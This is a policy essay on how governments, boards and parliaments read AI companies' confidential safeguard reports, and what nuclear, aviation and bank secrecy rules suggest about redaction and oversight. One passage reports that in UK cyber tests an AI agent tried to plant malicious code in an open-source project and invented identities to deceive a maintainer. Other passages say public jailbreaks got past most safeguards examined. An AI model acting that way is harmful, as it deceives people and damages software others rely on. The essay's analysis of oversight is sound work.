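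## Governments, parliaments and company boards as readers

A company can't ignore its own board or its government as easily as it can ignore METR, and both have powers that METR lacks. Under the Seoul commitments, companies should share what they can't publish with trusted actors such as governments. How much the public gains depends on whether boards and governments can act on a weak report, and on what they can tell the public.

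### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

The company leaders on OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group are the first to judge its Safeguards Reports. Under OpenAI's April 2025 policy, they consider how capable the model is, how someone might use it to cause severe harm, how well the safeguards work, and how much risk other companies' models already create. They can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. OpenAI's leadership, overseen by a board committee, can overrule them.

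OpenAI may lower its own safeguard requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must still protect its model better than the rival does. It must also announce the change, so outsiders would learn that the standard had dropped even if they never saw the report.

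A group like this makes it harder for a weak argument to pass, because staff have to write down their case, admit its limits and satisfy people who can demand more evidence. OpenAI documents the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can request a summary of the test results and the recommendation, excluding highly sensitive information. Someone who worked on a filter might notice if the summary overstated how well the filter performed, and any employee can report a suspected breach of the policy.

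Outsiders see only the final result. Suppose the group reviews safeguard reports for 100 models, 60 of which have adequate safeguards (invented figures). If it holds back half of the other 40, the company releases 80 models, and 75% of them have adequate safeguards. If it holds none back, the figure is 60%. The public can't tell which of these OpenAI's group does. In its policy, OpenAI promises to publish the reasons for a release, but not how often the group asks for more tests or how often leadership overrules it, although publishing those counts would not help attackers.

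### Anthropic's board and Trust

Anthropic's policy let its directors and the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust object to the safeguard report for Claude Opus 4 before release, but left the decision to two executives.

The trustees' objections carry some weight because Anthropic designed the Trust to choose a majority of the company's directors. But choosing directors is a slow way to fix a bad filter. The trustees' power to request an outside review of a risk report is more useful to the public because it can lead to a published verdict on a concern raised in private, though only if the trustees decide to use it.

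Directors and trustees also depend on what staff tell them. Reading more would not have helped them discover the unprotected contractor platforms, because Anthropic's staff had overlooked those platforms.

A visibly delayed release is better evidence of a company's internal discipline than a description of its procedures. In November 2026 the MP David Reed asked ministers about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). But a pause alone doesn't show whether managers, directors or trustees insisted on it.

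### What the government institutes receive

Government testers don't work for the company, so their opinion should count for more. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models before release, but they got this access through cooperation. CAISI's predecessor signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 that covered major new models before and after release. The UK government has memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page from a website that republishes parliamentary records, an MP asked in March 2026 whether the memoranda contained specific, measurable deliverables. The minister replied that they supported "industry cooperation" and pointed to the published texts.

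In 2025 Anthropic gave both institutes its safeguard reports and versions of its models without protections, and OpenAI let the UK testers read its monitors' reasoning. But the UK institute can't require companies to give any of this access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power to make companies share their models and that giving it that power would require legislation.

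Access to safeguard reports wouldn't be enough on its own. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) warns that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action "when public and company safety assessments differ". The institute could read a safeguard report and conclude that the protections were too weak, and the company could still release the model.

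The institutes can publish findings that are unfavourable to a developer. In November 2024 they released joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in which publicly known jailbreaks got past most of the safeguards the US testers examined. In 2026 the UK institute reported 19 unauthorised actions during cyber tests, 17 of them involving Anthropic's Mythos 5. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) describes one agent that tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to get a maintainer to approve it. The episode also raised questions about the institute's own containment, because it had deliberately enabled internet access and disabled the cyber safeguards.

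The UK government doesn't routinely say which models the institute has tested. Google DeepMind had disclosed that the institute tested Gemini 3 before release, and in January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given it the same access. The minister answered that the government does not give "a running commentary on models being tested", as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records. The institute's silence about a model may mean that it was satisfied, that it kept its objections private, or that it never received the model.

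Private testing can still protect people. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release, and fixing a jailbreak makes the public safer even if the company doesn't disclose it. Without disclosure, though, the public can't tell how much safer it is.

### The missing test of Claude Mythos 5.1

In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first submitting it to the UK institute. Like its predecessor, Mythos 5.1 has the same underlying model as a generally available version, Claude Fable 5.1, but vetted researchers can use it for sensitive cybersecurity and biology work that Fable blocks. The *Financial Times* broke the story, and its sources described concern in Whitehall and at the institute.

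When it announced the model, Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to give more domestic and international partners access. This is only a partial explanation, because it leaves out why the restriction applied to an allied government's testers. Ticong points out that Mythos 5 had also gone only to selected US organisations after a US government review, yet the UK institute was able to test it.

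A more likely reason emerged on 24 September, when *Politico* reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official said the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models, and described this as the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report.

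*Politico* wrote that Anthropic appeared to have complied. Anthropic declined to comment, so it isn't certain that the request explains the decision on Mythos 5.1. The trouble during the Mythos 5 tests may also have played a part, since Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations afterwards, but no public evidence connects that pause to the Mythos 5.1 decision.

The request reportedly also covered Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which all launched on 22 September (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

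Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported British fears that the US government would become the only one reviewing frontier AI. In the Commons, the opposition politician Ed Davey questioned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about the withheld model. The Cabinet Office said the institute "continues to collaborate closely" with companies including Anthropic.

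The White House soon backed down. On 11 October, 17 days after the request became public, the *Telegraph* reported that American developers could again give the UK institute early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). On 3 December a Foreign Office minister told Parliament that the institute was still testing the most capable models before deployment, but didn't say which ones.

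The interruption was short, but timing matters a lot for safeguards. The institute could have tested Fable 5.1 after release like any customer, but without the unprotected model, the classifier scores or the safeguard report. Even if Anthropic later supplied all of these, the testers would have lost the chance for their findings to change the safeguards before launch. The dispute also showed that the institute's access depends on the developer and the US government, neither of which it can command.

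### The American framework that nobody has published

The US government has more practical influence over releases than the UK government. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a republished CNBC story, cites sources who said in July 2026 that the administration was dictating which companies and organisations could use the newest models. The administration had already asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6. Stan, citing Bloomberg, adds that the government blocked Anthropic earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

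A White House official nevertheless told CNBC that the administration doesn't approve companies' releases. Both accounts could be accurate, because a company that wants to stay on good terms with the government may treat a request as an order, whether or not any law backs it.

The administration also has an AI security framework that it has declined to make public. Semafor reported that prominent organisations on the left and right had written a letter asking for its release and warning that a lack of accountability would probably reduce public trust in the government. There may be good reasons to keep some of the tests secret, as there are for a company's list of forbidden requests. But without at least an outline, people can't tell what a model has to pass, whether the review covers biological weapons as well as hacking, or what happens to a model that fails.

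This makes the government's actions very hard to interpret. If a company limits a model to US organisations after a federal review, the reviewers may have found its safeguards weak, or officials may have wanted American institutions to have it first. In Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), *Politico*'s source gave a reason much closer to the second explanation, and Reuters linked the request to concern about cybersecurity. Readers cannot tell from either account whether the safeguards against bioweapons are any good.

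President Trump's new AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models. In an accord with the White House, AI companies have also pledged to work with outside evaluators. The pledge may help people judge safeguard reports, but only if the evaluators can read the full text and publish what they think of it.

### The Commons committee's request

Parliaments are supposed to find out what governments and companies know, but the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has had trouble getting information from both. The committee's chair complained in a letter to the director of the AI Security Institute (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*) that a July request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The date the institute then proposed fell in a parliamentary recess.

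The committee also invited Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to give evidence in October. *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) lists its questions, including whether companies should be able to decide for themselves if a model needs independent safety testing. In November the committee identified ten gaps in the UK's rules. The government has no statutory power to obtain models or halt a release, and nobody independently verifies companies' safety claims.

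On 27 November Byrne asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he also wanted to know the basis for each redaction and would have accepted the missing material in another form.

On 4 December, White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to provide either the report or the omitted material, and gave the same commercial reason for all the redactions. Without an explanation for each redaction, the committee can't tell whether that reason applies to all of them. White said that Anthropic continues to assess the trade-off between secrecy and verification, and pointed to the safety legislation that Dario Amodei has proposed.

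Byrne wrote back the same day. He noted that Anthropic itself had called METR's findings serious, and said his committee needed evidence to "judge the risks faced by our country and constituents". He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

Both of Byrne's letters were requests, although the committee has stronger powers. Its authority comes mainly from the Commons' Standing Order No. 152, which lets it send for people, papers and records. If someone defies a formal order, the House can find them in contempt, but it hasn't fined anyone since 1666. It also has no practical way to enforce an order against executives or files in California. The committee could summon White, who represents the company in the UK, but she may not have the redacted material.

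Committees have occasionally found a way around this problem. In 2018 a different Commons committee ordered an American software executive who was visiting London to hand over internal Facebook documents that a Californian court had sealed. It then published many of them. Parliamentary privilege protects a committee from lawsuits over what it publishes, which helps explain why a company might hesitate to send MPs its secrets. Anthropic could reasonably ask for firm terms before it shares anything, such as requiring members to read the report in a supervised room and keep no copies.

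The eleven MPs on the committee would not become experts by reading METR's full assessment, so they would need technical advisers. They would be even less suited to reading a bioweapons threat model. But they could easily judge whether a company had a good reason to withhold the number of hours its testers spent, and they could state their judgment publicly.

### Acting on a report or speaking about it

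A government that can block a release can reassure the public without publishing anything. If people know that officials read the safeguard report, applied a clear standard and could have stopped the release, they can infer from the release that the officials didn't object. A government without that power can offer similar reassurance by publishing its conclusion. If it can neither block the release nor publish a conclusion, its testers may still find flaws that the company fixes, but their review gives outsiders no more reason to believe a particular report.

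| Reader | Power over a release | What the public hears |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Makes a recommendation that leadership can reject | OpenAI's reasons for releasing the model |
| Anthropic's board and Trust | Directors can overrule managers; the Trust helps choose the directors | An outside reviewer's verdict, if the Trust requests one |
| UK AI Security Institute | None | Some findings, but not which models it has tested |
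| US government | Has restricted who can use some models | Some of CAISI's findings, but not the security framework |
| EU AI Office | Can request evidence; the Commission can order a recall | The company's own summary |
| Commons committee | None | Whatever the committee publishes |

The UK institute could say more than it does. The US government can take actions that it does not fully explain. In Europe, the Commission has the legal power to act on a Model Report, but its inaction can reassure the public only if people are confident that officials have read the report closely.

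Giving the UK institute a right to see models would take an act of Parliament, but the British government could tell the public more about the institute's current work much sooner. For each major release, the government could announce whether the institute had received the model beforehand, how many days it had for testing, whether it had read the full safeguard report and whether it had outstanding objections. Announcing an objection could draw attackers to an unfixed flaw, so that disclosure might have to wait until the flaw was repaired. Disclosing the other three facts carries no such risk, and would at least let people distinguish models the institute had examined from those it had never seen.

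## Lessons from nuclear, aviation and other protected-information rules

Governments have long kept security details from the public while still giving it some assurance. American nuclear plants, airports and banks all hide some of their weaknesses, but regulators, and sometimes opponents, can read about them. The nuclear and aviation rules are the most useful to compare with AI because they cover sensitive but unclassified information, much of it held by private companies.

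### What the nuclear rules protect

Section 147 of the Atomic Energy Act requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants, to prohibit unauthorised disclosure of *Safeguards Information*. "Safeguards" here means protection against theft and sabotage, not the filters and monitoring that AI companies use.

The section, in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, covers only a particular company's detailed security measures, its methods of accounting for nuclear material, and the location of certain vital equipment. It applies only if disclosure is reasonably likely to do serious harm "by significantly increasing the likelihood of theft, diversion, or sabotage". A plant owner therefore can't use the label just because a document would help a competitor or bring bad press. Other rules protect trade secrets. Anthropic's note on its May 2025 safeguard report gave both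 security and commercial reasons for cuts, and readers couldn't tell which applied to a given cut.

Congress also limited what the NRC can keep secret. It must apply the minimum restrictions needed, and whenever it issues a new rule or order, it must justify the restrictions to Congress and describe alternatives. The NRC can't withhold the information from authorised congressional committees or prohibit people from disclosing the routes and quantities of nuclear shipments. Anyone who thinks it has applied the label too broadly can go to court. The NRC also had to report to Congress every quarter on how it was applying these rules, but that requirement ended in 2000.

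The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Safeguards Information* lists the protected information in detail, including alarm layouts, patrol routes, and the size, weapons and arrival times of the forces that would respond to an attack. Several items are exempt if the public could easily see them.

The regulation keeps details of a weakness secret until the plant has corrected it. Even then, officials have to consider how disclosure would affect other plants with similar security systems before releasing them. The same rule makes sense for jailbreaks, since one that no longer works on Claude might still work on another company's model.

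Some information also needs protection only for a limited time. The schedule for a series of nuclear shipments loses its protection ten days after the last shipment, when an attacker can no longer use it to plan an ambush. In 2005 the NRC proposed a second category, with lighter handling rules, for information whose disclosure would do less harm.

The nuclear rules make part of the threat model public and keep the rest confidential. Plants must be able to resist well-trained, dedicated attackers who may have automatic weapons, a vehicle bomb and help from an insider. That description appears in a public regulation, but the document detailing the attackers' characteristics is protected as Safeguards Information. Similarly, OpenAI described two types of attacker for ChatGPT agent but withheld the critical steps.

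Under the nuclear rule, every document containing Safeguards Information must give the name and title of the person who decided that it qualified, and the date of that decision. No AI company publishes the name of the person responsible for each redaction. But the nuclear rule doesn't generally require anyone to mark which paragraphs are sensitive, so one sensitive paragraph can keep a mostly harmless document withheld until someone requests a review.

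### Opponents in the hearing room

To read Safeguards Information, a person normally needs a work-related reason (a *need to know*), an FBI criminal history check, and a finding that they are trustworthy. Anyone who acquires the information must protect it, whether or not they work for a nuclear plant. According to NRC training slides, a wilful violation is a felony.

People who oppose a plant can sometimes get access to Safeguards Information as well. When the NRC holds a formal hearing, for example over a licence, a party can ask to see information that bears on its case. Whoever originated the information first decides whether the party needs to know it, unless the NRC's staff also have a copy, in which case they decide. If the party disagrees, the official presiding over the hearing settles the dispute, so the plant's owner doesn't have the final say.

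No opponent in a hearing reads an AI developer's safeguard report, looking for mistakes and with no relationship with the company to protect. METR and the government institutes read confidential material because companies let them, and they want to keep that access.

This access is limited, because the opponent has to pass the same checks as everyone else and can't tell the public what the documents contain. It also depends on a hearing, and no AI company needs a licence to release a model. Still, the NRC (2014) gives a good reason to allow as much access as is safe, which is to let people "meaningfully participate in the regulatory process".

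### What the public learns from mock attacks

The NRC tests plants' security through *force-on-force* exercises rather than relying on written security plans. In these exercises, a mock attack team tries to get into a plant and simulate damage to important equipment. NucNet's *NRC Publishes Annual Report to Congress on Nuclear Security Inspections* explains that whenever inspectors find a problem, the NRC makes sure the plant fixes it immediately or compensates with other measures. The NRC keeps the details secret.

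By law, the NRC must tell two congressional committees the results of each exercise and what the plant did about them, in both classified and unclassified form, as its *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* explains. The public can read the unclassified version, which describes how the inspections work and gives combined results for the year. For example, the NRC (2024) announced that it carried out 184 security inspections in 2023.

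An AI company's bug bounty is also a mock attack, but the company designs it, decides whether the results are good enough and chooses what to publish. Anthropic, for example, left out how many testers took part in its 2025 bounty.

People who live near a plant can't tell from combined results how their own plant did. Combined results would be even less useful for AI, where there are only a few leading developers and, as FAR.AI's leaderboard showed, the differences between them are large. If testers found eight universal jailbreaks across four companies (an invented figure), readers wouldn't know whether each company had two or one company had all eight.

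### Aviation's broader label

The aviation label, *Sensitive Security Information* (SSI), dates from the 1970s. After a series of hijackings, Congress let the Federal Aviation Administration withhold information whose release would endanger air travellers. The agency expanded the category after the 1988 Lockerbie bombing, and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) took it over after the attacks of September 2001.

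The main provision, section 114(r) of the U.S. Code's *Title 49* (2019), is broader than the nuclear one. TSA must prohibit disclosure of information if its Administrator decides that releasing it would harm transportation security, invade someone's privacy, or reveal a trade secret or confidential commercial information. The same label therefore covers both security and business secrets, so readers can't tell from it which kind is being withheld.

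TSA divides SSI into 16 categories, including vulnerability assessments, security training materials and confidential business information. As GAO's *Clear Policies and Oversight Needed for Designation of Sensitive Security Information* (2005) explains, four of them apply automatically and eleven require judgement. The last is a catch-all for anything else, which requires a written decision. (GAO, the Government Accountability Office, audits federal agencies for Congress.)

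Airlines, airports and others who help protect transport can read Sensitive Security Information (SSI) if they need it for that work. Since October 2006, people suing in federal court have also been able to see it, but they must show a substantial need for the information and that they can't get an equivalent elsewhere without undue hardship. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) or the judge must also find that access wouldn't put the country at risk, and the party or its lawyer must pass a background check, which takes about three weeks.

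Litigants rarely used this route at first. According to GAO's *Transportation Security Administration's Processes for Designating and Releasing Sensitive Security Information* (2007), they asked for SSI nine times in the law's first year, and only one pressed TSA for a final decision, receiving part of the material. Before the law, TSA refused litigants all access to SSI but let judges examine documents privately.

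The same law requires TSA to release certain SSI on request once it is at least three years old, unless the information still needs protection. TSA officials told GAO that they look at a document's content, not its age. The three-year rule therefore mainly prompts another review and does not make release automatic.

Congress also barred officials from using the label to conceal a violation of law, inefficiency or an administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that doesn't need protection. California's SB 53 requires a developer to justify its redactions but doesn't list prohibited reasons for them.

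### How officials misused the label

GAO's 2005 audit found that anyone at TSA could label information as sensitive security information (SSI), with no written guidance beyond the regulations. TSA couldn't tell auditors how many employees did so or how many documents they had labelled. It had marked some of its answers to a congressional subcommittee as SSI, although a month earlier it hadn't treated the same information as sensitive. TSA's own security board wrote that identifying SSI was "marked by confusion and disagreement".

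In 2003 and 2004, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) processed 228 public-records requests that involved Sensitive Security Information (SSI). It granted 155 in part, denied 73 and granted none in full. A record that contains some SSI should be released with redactions, so these figures don't prove that TSA withheld too much. But TSA tended to leave SSI labels in place unless someone outside the agency asked for the document.

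Better rules helped. When GAO reviewed TSA again in 2007, the agency had written guidance with examples and trained more than 90% of its staff. Because TSA had also updated its policies, 282 documents that it had reported to Congress as entirely SSI no longer qualified for full protection. GAO concluded that TSA had acted on all of GAO's recommendations.

But GAO had mainly examined whether TSA had good procedures, not whether senior officials followed them when the information was awkward. *Pseudo-Classification of Executive Branch Documents* (2014), a report by the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, found that they sometimes didn't. The yearly outside review in Anthropic's 2025 policy was similarly limited to procedures.

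In 2009, several news organisations requested video of Congressman Jason Chaffetz going through an airport checkpoint. TSA's Sensitive Security Information (SSI) Office, staffed by career employees, reviewed the video and found nothing sensitive. Senior officials overruled the office, and TSA released the video with the pat-down blurred. The office's former director, Andrew Colsky, also told the committee of "extreme pressure" to label embarrassing documents about body scanners as SSI. Some of his testimony was second-hand, but internal emails support the account of the video.

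TSA could also be careless with information that its own experts wanted to protect. In 2008 its public affairs office posted body scanner images online, although the SSI Office had designated them as SSI. The agency later refused to give similar images to a privacy group. Officials also told reporters about air marshals on particular flights. The Administrator had the authority to make one such disclosure, and he argued that it had "real and timely security benefits". But the committee found that TSA repeatedly released information without the written explanations it was supposed to provide.

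Outsiders can test any secrecy label by checking whether the people who apply it publish the same kind of information when it suits them. For example, an AI company that reports how many hours its testers spent when the result is good would find it hard to argue that the same figure is too dangerous to release after a bad result.

Even the ban on withholding information to hide embarrassment is difficult to enforce, because officials don't usually write down a bad motive. In 2011 the Department of Homeland Security accused Chaffetz of unlawfully releasing sensitive security information (SSI) about airport security breaches. Colsky examined the document and thought the label might have been improper, since the figures were totals of no value to an enemy and other parts were already public. The committee could make that judgement because, unlike most readers, it had the document and a former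 insider willing to explain it.

The committee credited TSA with significant improvements after its investigation. But the department's Inspector General concluded that TSA was "abusing its stewardship" of the programme, according to *TSA Found to be Abusing Pseudo-Classification System (Again)*, an article by POGO, a group that campaigns against government secrecy.

Part of the reason employees label too many documents as protected may be that the nuclear and aviation laws punish people for disclosing too much but set no penalty for labelling too much. An employee who is unsure about a document is therefore safer labelling it.

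### The air marshal who told a reporter

In July 2003 TSA briefed its air marshals about a plot to hijack passenger planes. A few days later Robert MacLean, a marshal in Las Vegas, received a text message cancelling all overnight missions from the city until early August. His supervisor told him the agency wanted to save money on hotels. MacLean believed the cancellations were dangerous and illegal. He called the Inspector General's office, where an agent told him nothing could be done, and then he told a reporter. After the story ran, members of Congress objected to the cancellations, and within 24 hours TSA put the marshals back on the flights.

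TSA fired MacLean in 2006 after learning that he was the source. According to the House committee, TSA labelled the text message as SSI only after firing him. MacLean argued that he was a whistleblower. Federal law protects employees who reveal what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law or a specific danger to the public, unless the disclosure is "specifically prohibited by law".

In *Dep't of Homeland Sec. v. MacLean* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that TSA's secrecy regulations didn't count as "law" under the whistleblower statute. Congress had written "law, rule, or regulation" elsewhere in the same sentence of the statute, so it presumably meant something narrower by "law" alone. If "law" included regulations, an agency could escape the statute by writing a regulation against whistleblowing. Section 114(r) didn't prohibit MacLean's disclosure either, because it only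 required TSA to write regulations and left the agency a lot of discretion over what they covered.

The two dissenting justices thought that the prohibition came from Congress, because Congress had ordered TSA to keep such information secret. They also pointed out that Congress could reverse the result with slightly different wording.

The government warned that a win for MacLean would endanger safety, because the secrecy of security information would depend on the personal judgement of each of TSA's 60,000 employees, most of whom wouldn't know why the agency had made a particular decision. The majority called these concerns legitimate but left them to Congress or the president. An AI company could make the same argument about an engineer who thinks a filter is too weak but hasn't seen the account monitoring behind it.

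The government also conceded that the statute would have let an employee reveal that marshals would be missing from important flights, as long as the employee didn't name the flights. That would probably have been enough to cause a scandal, and would have given a hijacker much less information. Similarly, someone at Anthropic who had noticed the unprotected contractor platforms could have warned that the bioweapon classifiers weren't running everywhere, without naming the platforms.

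The whistleblower law in MacLean's case covers federal employees, so it wouldn't help staff at an AI company. But the majority's reasoning about agencies applies just as well to companies. If a developer's own confidentiality rules could override whistleblower protection, the developer could decide which of its failures anyone was allowed to report. Protection can also come very late, as it did for MacLean, who won almost nine years after TSA fired him.

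### Infrastructure, chemical plants and banks

Companies can voluntarily report weaknesses to the Department of Homeland Security as Protected Critical Infrastructure Information. The public can't obtain the reports through records requests, opponents can't use them directly in civil lawsuits, and agencies can't use them for other regulatory purposes without the company's consent. A federal employee who knowingly leaks the reports can go to prison for up to a year.

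Similar protection might persuade AI companies to tell government testers about failures that the companies would otherwise avoid looking for. But officials could then learn that a safeguard was weak and be unable to use the company's report to force the company to act. The American rules partly deal with this by letting regulators act on the same facts if they obtain them independently.

*Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information* covered the security plans of chemical plants that might attract terrorists. The government approved the plans and inspected the plants. Congress let the programme's legal authority expire in July 2023, so the government could no longer enforce the standards or inspect the plants under them. The plans were still just as useful to an attacker, so the reasons for keeping them secret remained, but the public lost the inspections that had given it some assurance.

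American bank supervisors keep their ratings and inspection reports secret, and a bank may not publish its own rating. But the Federal Reserve also runs *stress tests*, which estimate how much each large bank would lose in a hypothetical recession, and publishes each bank's results. In the first tests, in 2009, it examined 19 companies and told 10 of them to raise a total of about $75 billion.

The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 showed how little confidential supervision can achieve by itself. The Federal Reserve's review later disclosed that the bank had 31 unresolved warnings from supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks. Supervisors had the evidence and the legal powers to act, but they acted too slowly. Investors and depositors couldn't press the bank about warnings they had never seen, and its first stress test was not due until 2024. Confidential supervision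 of AI could fail in the same way if the EU's AI Office is slow to act on the reports it reads.

### The regimes compared

| Regime | Who defines the category | Who applies the label | Who can read the details | Who can challenge the secrecy | What the public still gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Safeguards Information | Congress and the NRC | Authorised people at companies and the NRC | Vetted people with a need to know, including some opponents in hearings; Congress | Parties to hearings; anyone who sues for a record | A general description of the attackers; combined inspection results |
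| Sensitive Security Information | Congress and TSA | TSA, other agencies and transport companies | People with a need to know; some litigants; Congress | Litigants; anyone who sues for a record | Redacted records; occasional audits |
| Protected Critical Infrastructure Information | Congress and Homeland Security | The company asks and Homeland Security confirms | Mainly officials and contractors with a need to know | Anyone who sues for a record, on narrow grounds | General warnings based on the reports |
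| Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information (programme lapsed in 2023) | Congress and Homeland Security | Chemical plants and Homeland Security | Trained people with a need to know | Anyone who sues for a record, on narrow grounds | The list of chemicals covered |
| Bank supervision | Congress and bank regulators | Bank regulators | Regulators and the bank's own leaders | Banks can appeal their ratings; the public has little chance | Stress-test results for each large bank |
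| AI safeguard reports | Mostly the developer | The developer | Readers the developer chooses; the AI Office for companies that sign the EU code | Some reviewers can object; officials can investigate | A redacted version or summary written by the developer |

### Secrecy without an inspector

AI companies have most of the secrecy that these regimes allow, but much less supervision. A nuclear plant can withhold its security plan from the public, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets the standard, approves the plan and tests the plant's defences with mock attacks. An AI developer subject only to American law usually writes its own standard, judges whether it has met it, and decides what to leave out of the published account.

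An AI regulator modeled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) would have a harder job than the NRC, because people know much more about guarding a building than about evaluating an AI filter. If the regulator had to approve safeguards now, it might set a poor standard and officially endorse weak products.

But inspectors could check simple facts without waiting for that science. The NRC's routine inspections cover who can enter a plant and how the plant vets them. An AI inspector could ask for a list of every place where people can use a model and check that the classifiers run in each one. That would probably have exposed the gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms. The inspector could also check how outside vendors vet their contractors.

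Secrecy also protects an AI filter less than it protects a nuclear plant. Someone testing how quickly a plant's guards respond risks being caught or shot, while a customer can test a filter repeatedly from home. The nuclear rules are therefore a better precedent for hiding how a company detects suspicious accounts than for hiding how its filters perform.

TSA's misuse of the aviation label is a warning, but an imperfect guide to how companies behave. Some TSA employees may have labelled harmless documents because they feared getting into trouble for a leak. That fear should matter less at a company that owns the information and can publish it whenever it likes. But companies may have a commercial motive for secrecy that TSA lacked, because a weak safeguard report can delay a product worth billions of dollars. TSA also misused its label despite repeated scrutiny from auditors and Congress,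 and few redactions by AI companies have received such scrutiny.

### Borrowing from the banks

Dario Amodei compares outside evaluators to bank supervisors, but bank supervisors keep most of their findings secret, while he wants evaluators to be able to publish theirs. His proposal would give the public more information than bank supervision does, but the evaluators working inside the company would have less legal authority than bank supervisors.

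Stress tests may be the more useful part of the banking model. They suit an industry with a few large companies because regulators give every company the same test and publish each one's result. For AI, a government body could choose the requests and the testers, set the same time limit for every company, and publish how long each model's safeguards lasted. FAR.AI's leaderboard already does some of this, but its testers have only the access the public has.

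Publishing a bad result might lead depositors to withdraw their money from a weak bank, or attackers to target a weak model. In 2009 the US government dealt with the risk to banks by offering capital to those that couldn't raise it themselves. An AI regulator could give a company time to fix its safeguards before publishing its score, or require the company to limit access to the model until it fixed them.

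The Federal Reserve long kept parts of its stress-test models secret so that banks couldn't tailor their business to the test. Banks argued for years that they couldn't challenge a result without knowing how the Fed had calculated it, and some sued in 2024. In 2025 the Fed proposed publishing the models. An AI regulator would need to keep its test requests secret, since a company could train a filter to block exactly those requests. It could still publish its scoring method and a few harmless examples, which would let companies dispute a bad grade.

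### Sorting a safeguard report by the nuclear rules

If Anthropic had followed something like the nuclear rules, its May 2025 report would have kept secret the steps where a novice most needs help, just as the nuclear rules keep secret the detailed characteristics of a plant's potential attackers. The public would still have received a general description of the attackers, which Anthropic did provide.

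Any jailbreak that still worked would stay secret too. Anthropic reported effective fixes for all the methods testers found in its bounty, so those would count as corrected weaknesses. Before describing these methods, the company would have to consider whether they might work on other developers' models. If so, it could wait or describe them only in general terms.

Anthropic would find it very hard to withhold the number of testers and the hours they spent. It would have to show that publishing these figures would significantly increase the chance of an attack, and it's difficult to imagine how. It could try to protect them as trade secrets, but it would have to make that claim separately, and readers would know that the reason was commercial.

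The nuclear rules wouldn't help with a figure that Anthropic had never put in its report, because a label can protect only recorded information. If a plant hasn't recorded how long its defences last, the NRC can send a team to find out, a power that AI regulators mostly lack.
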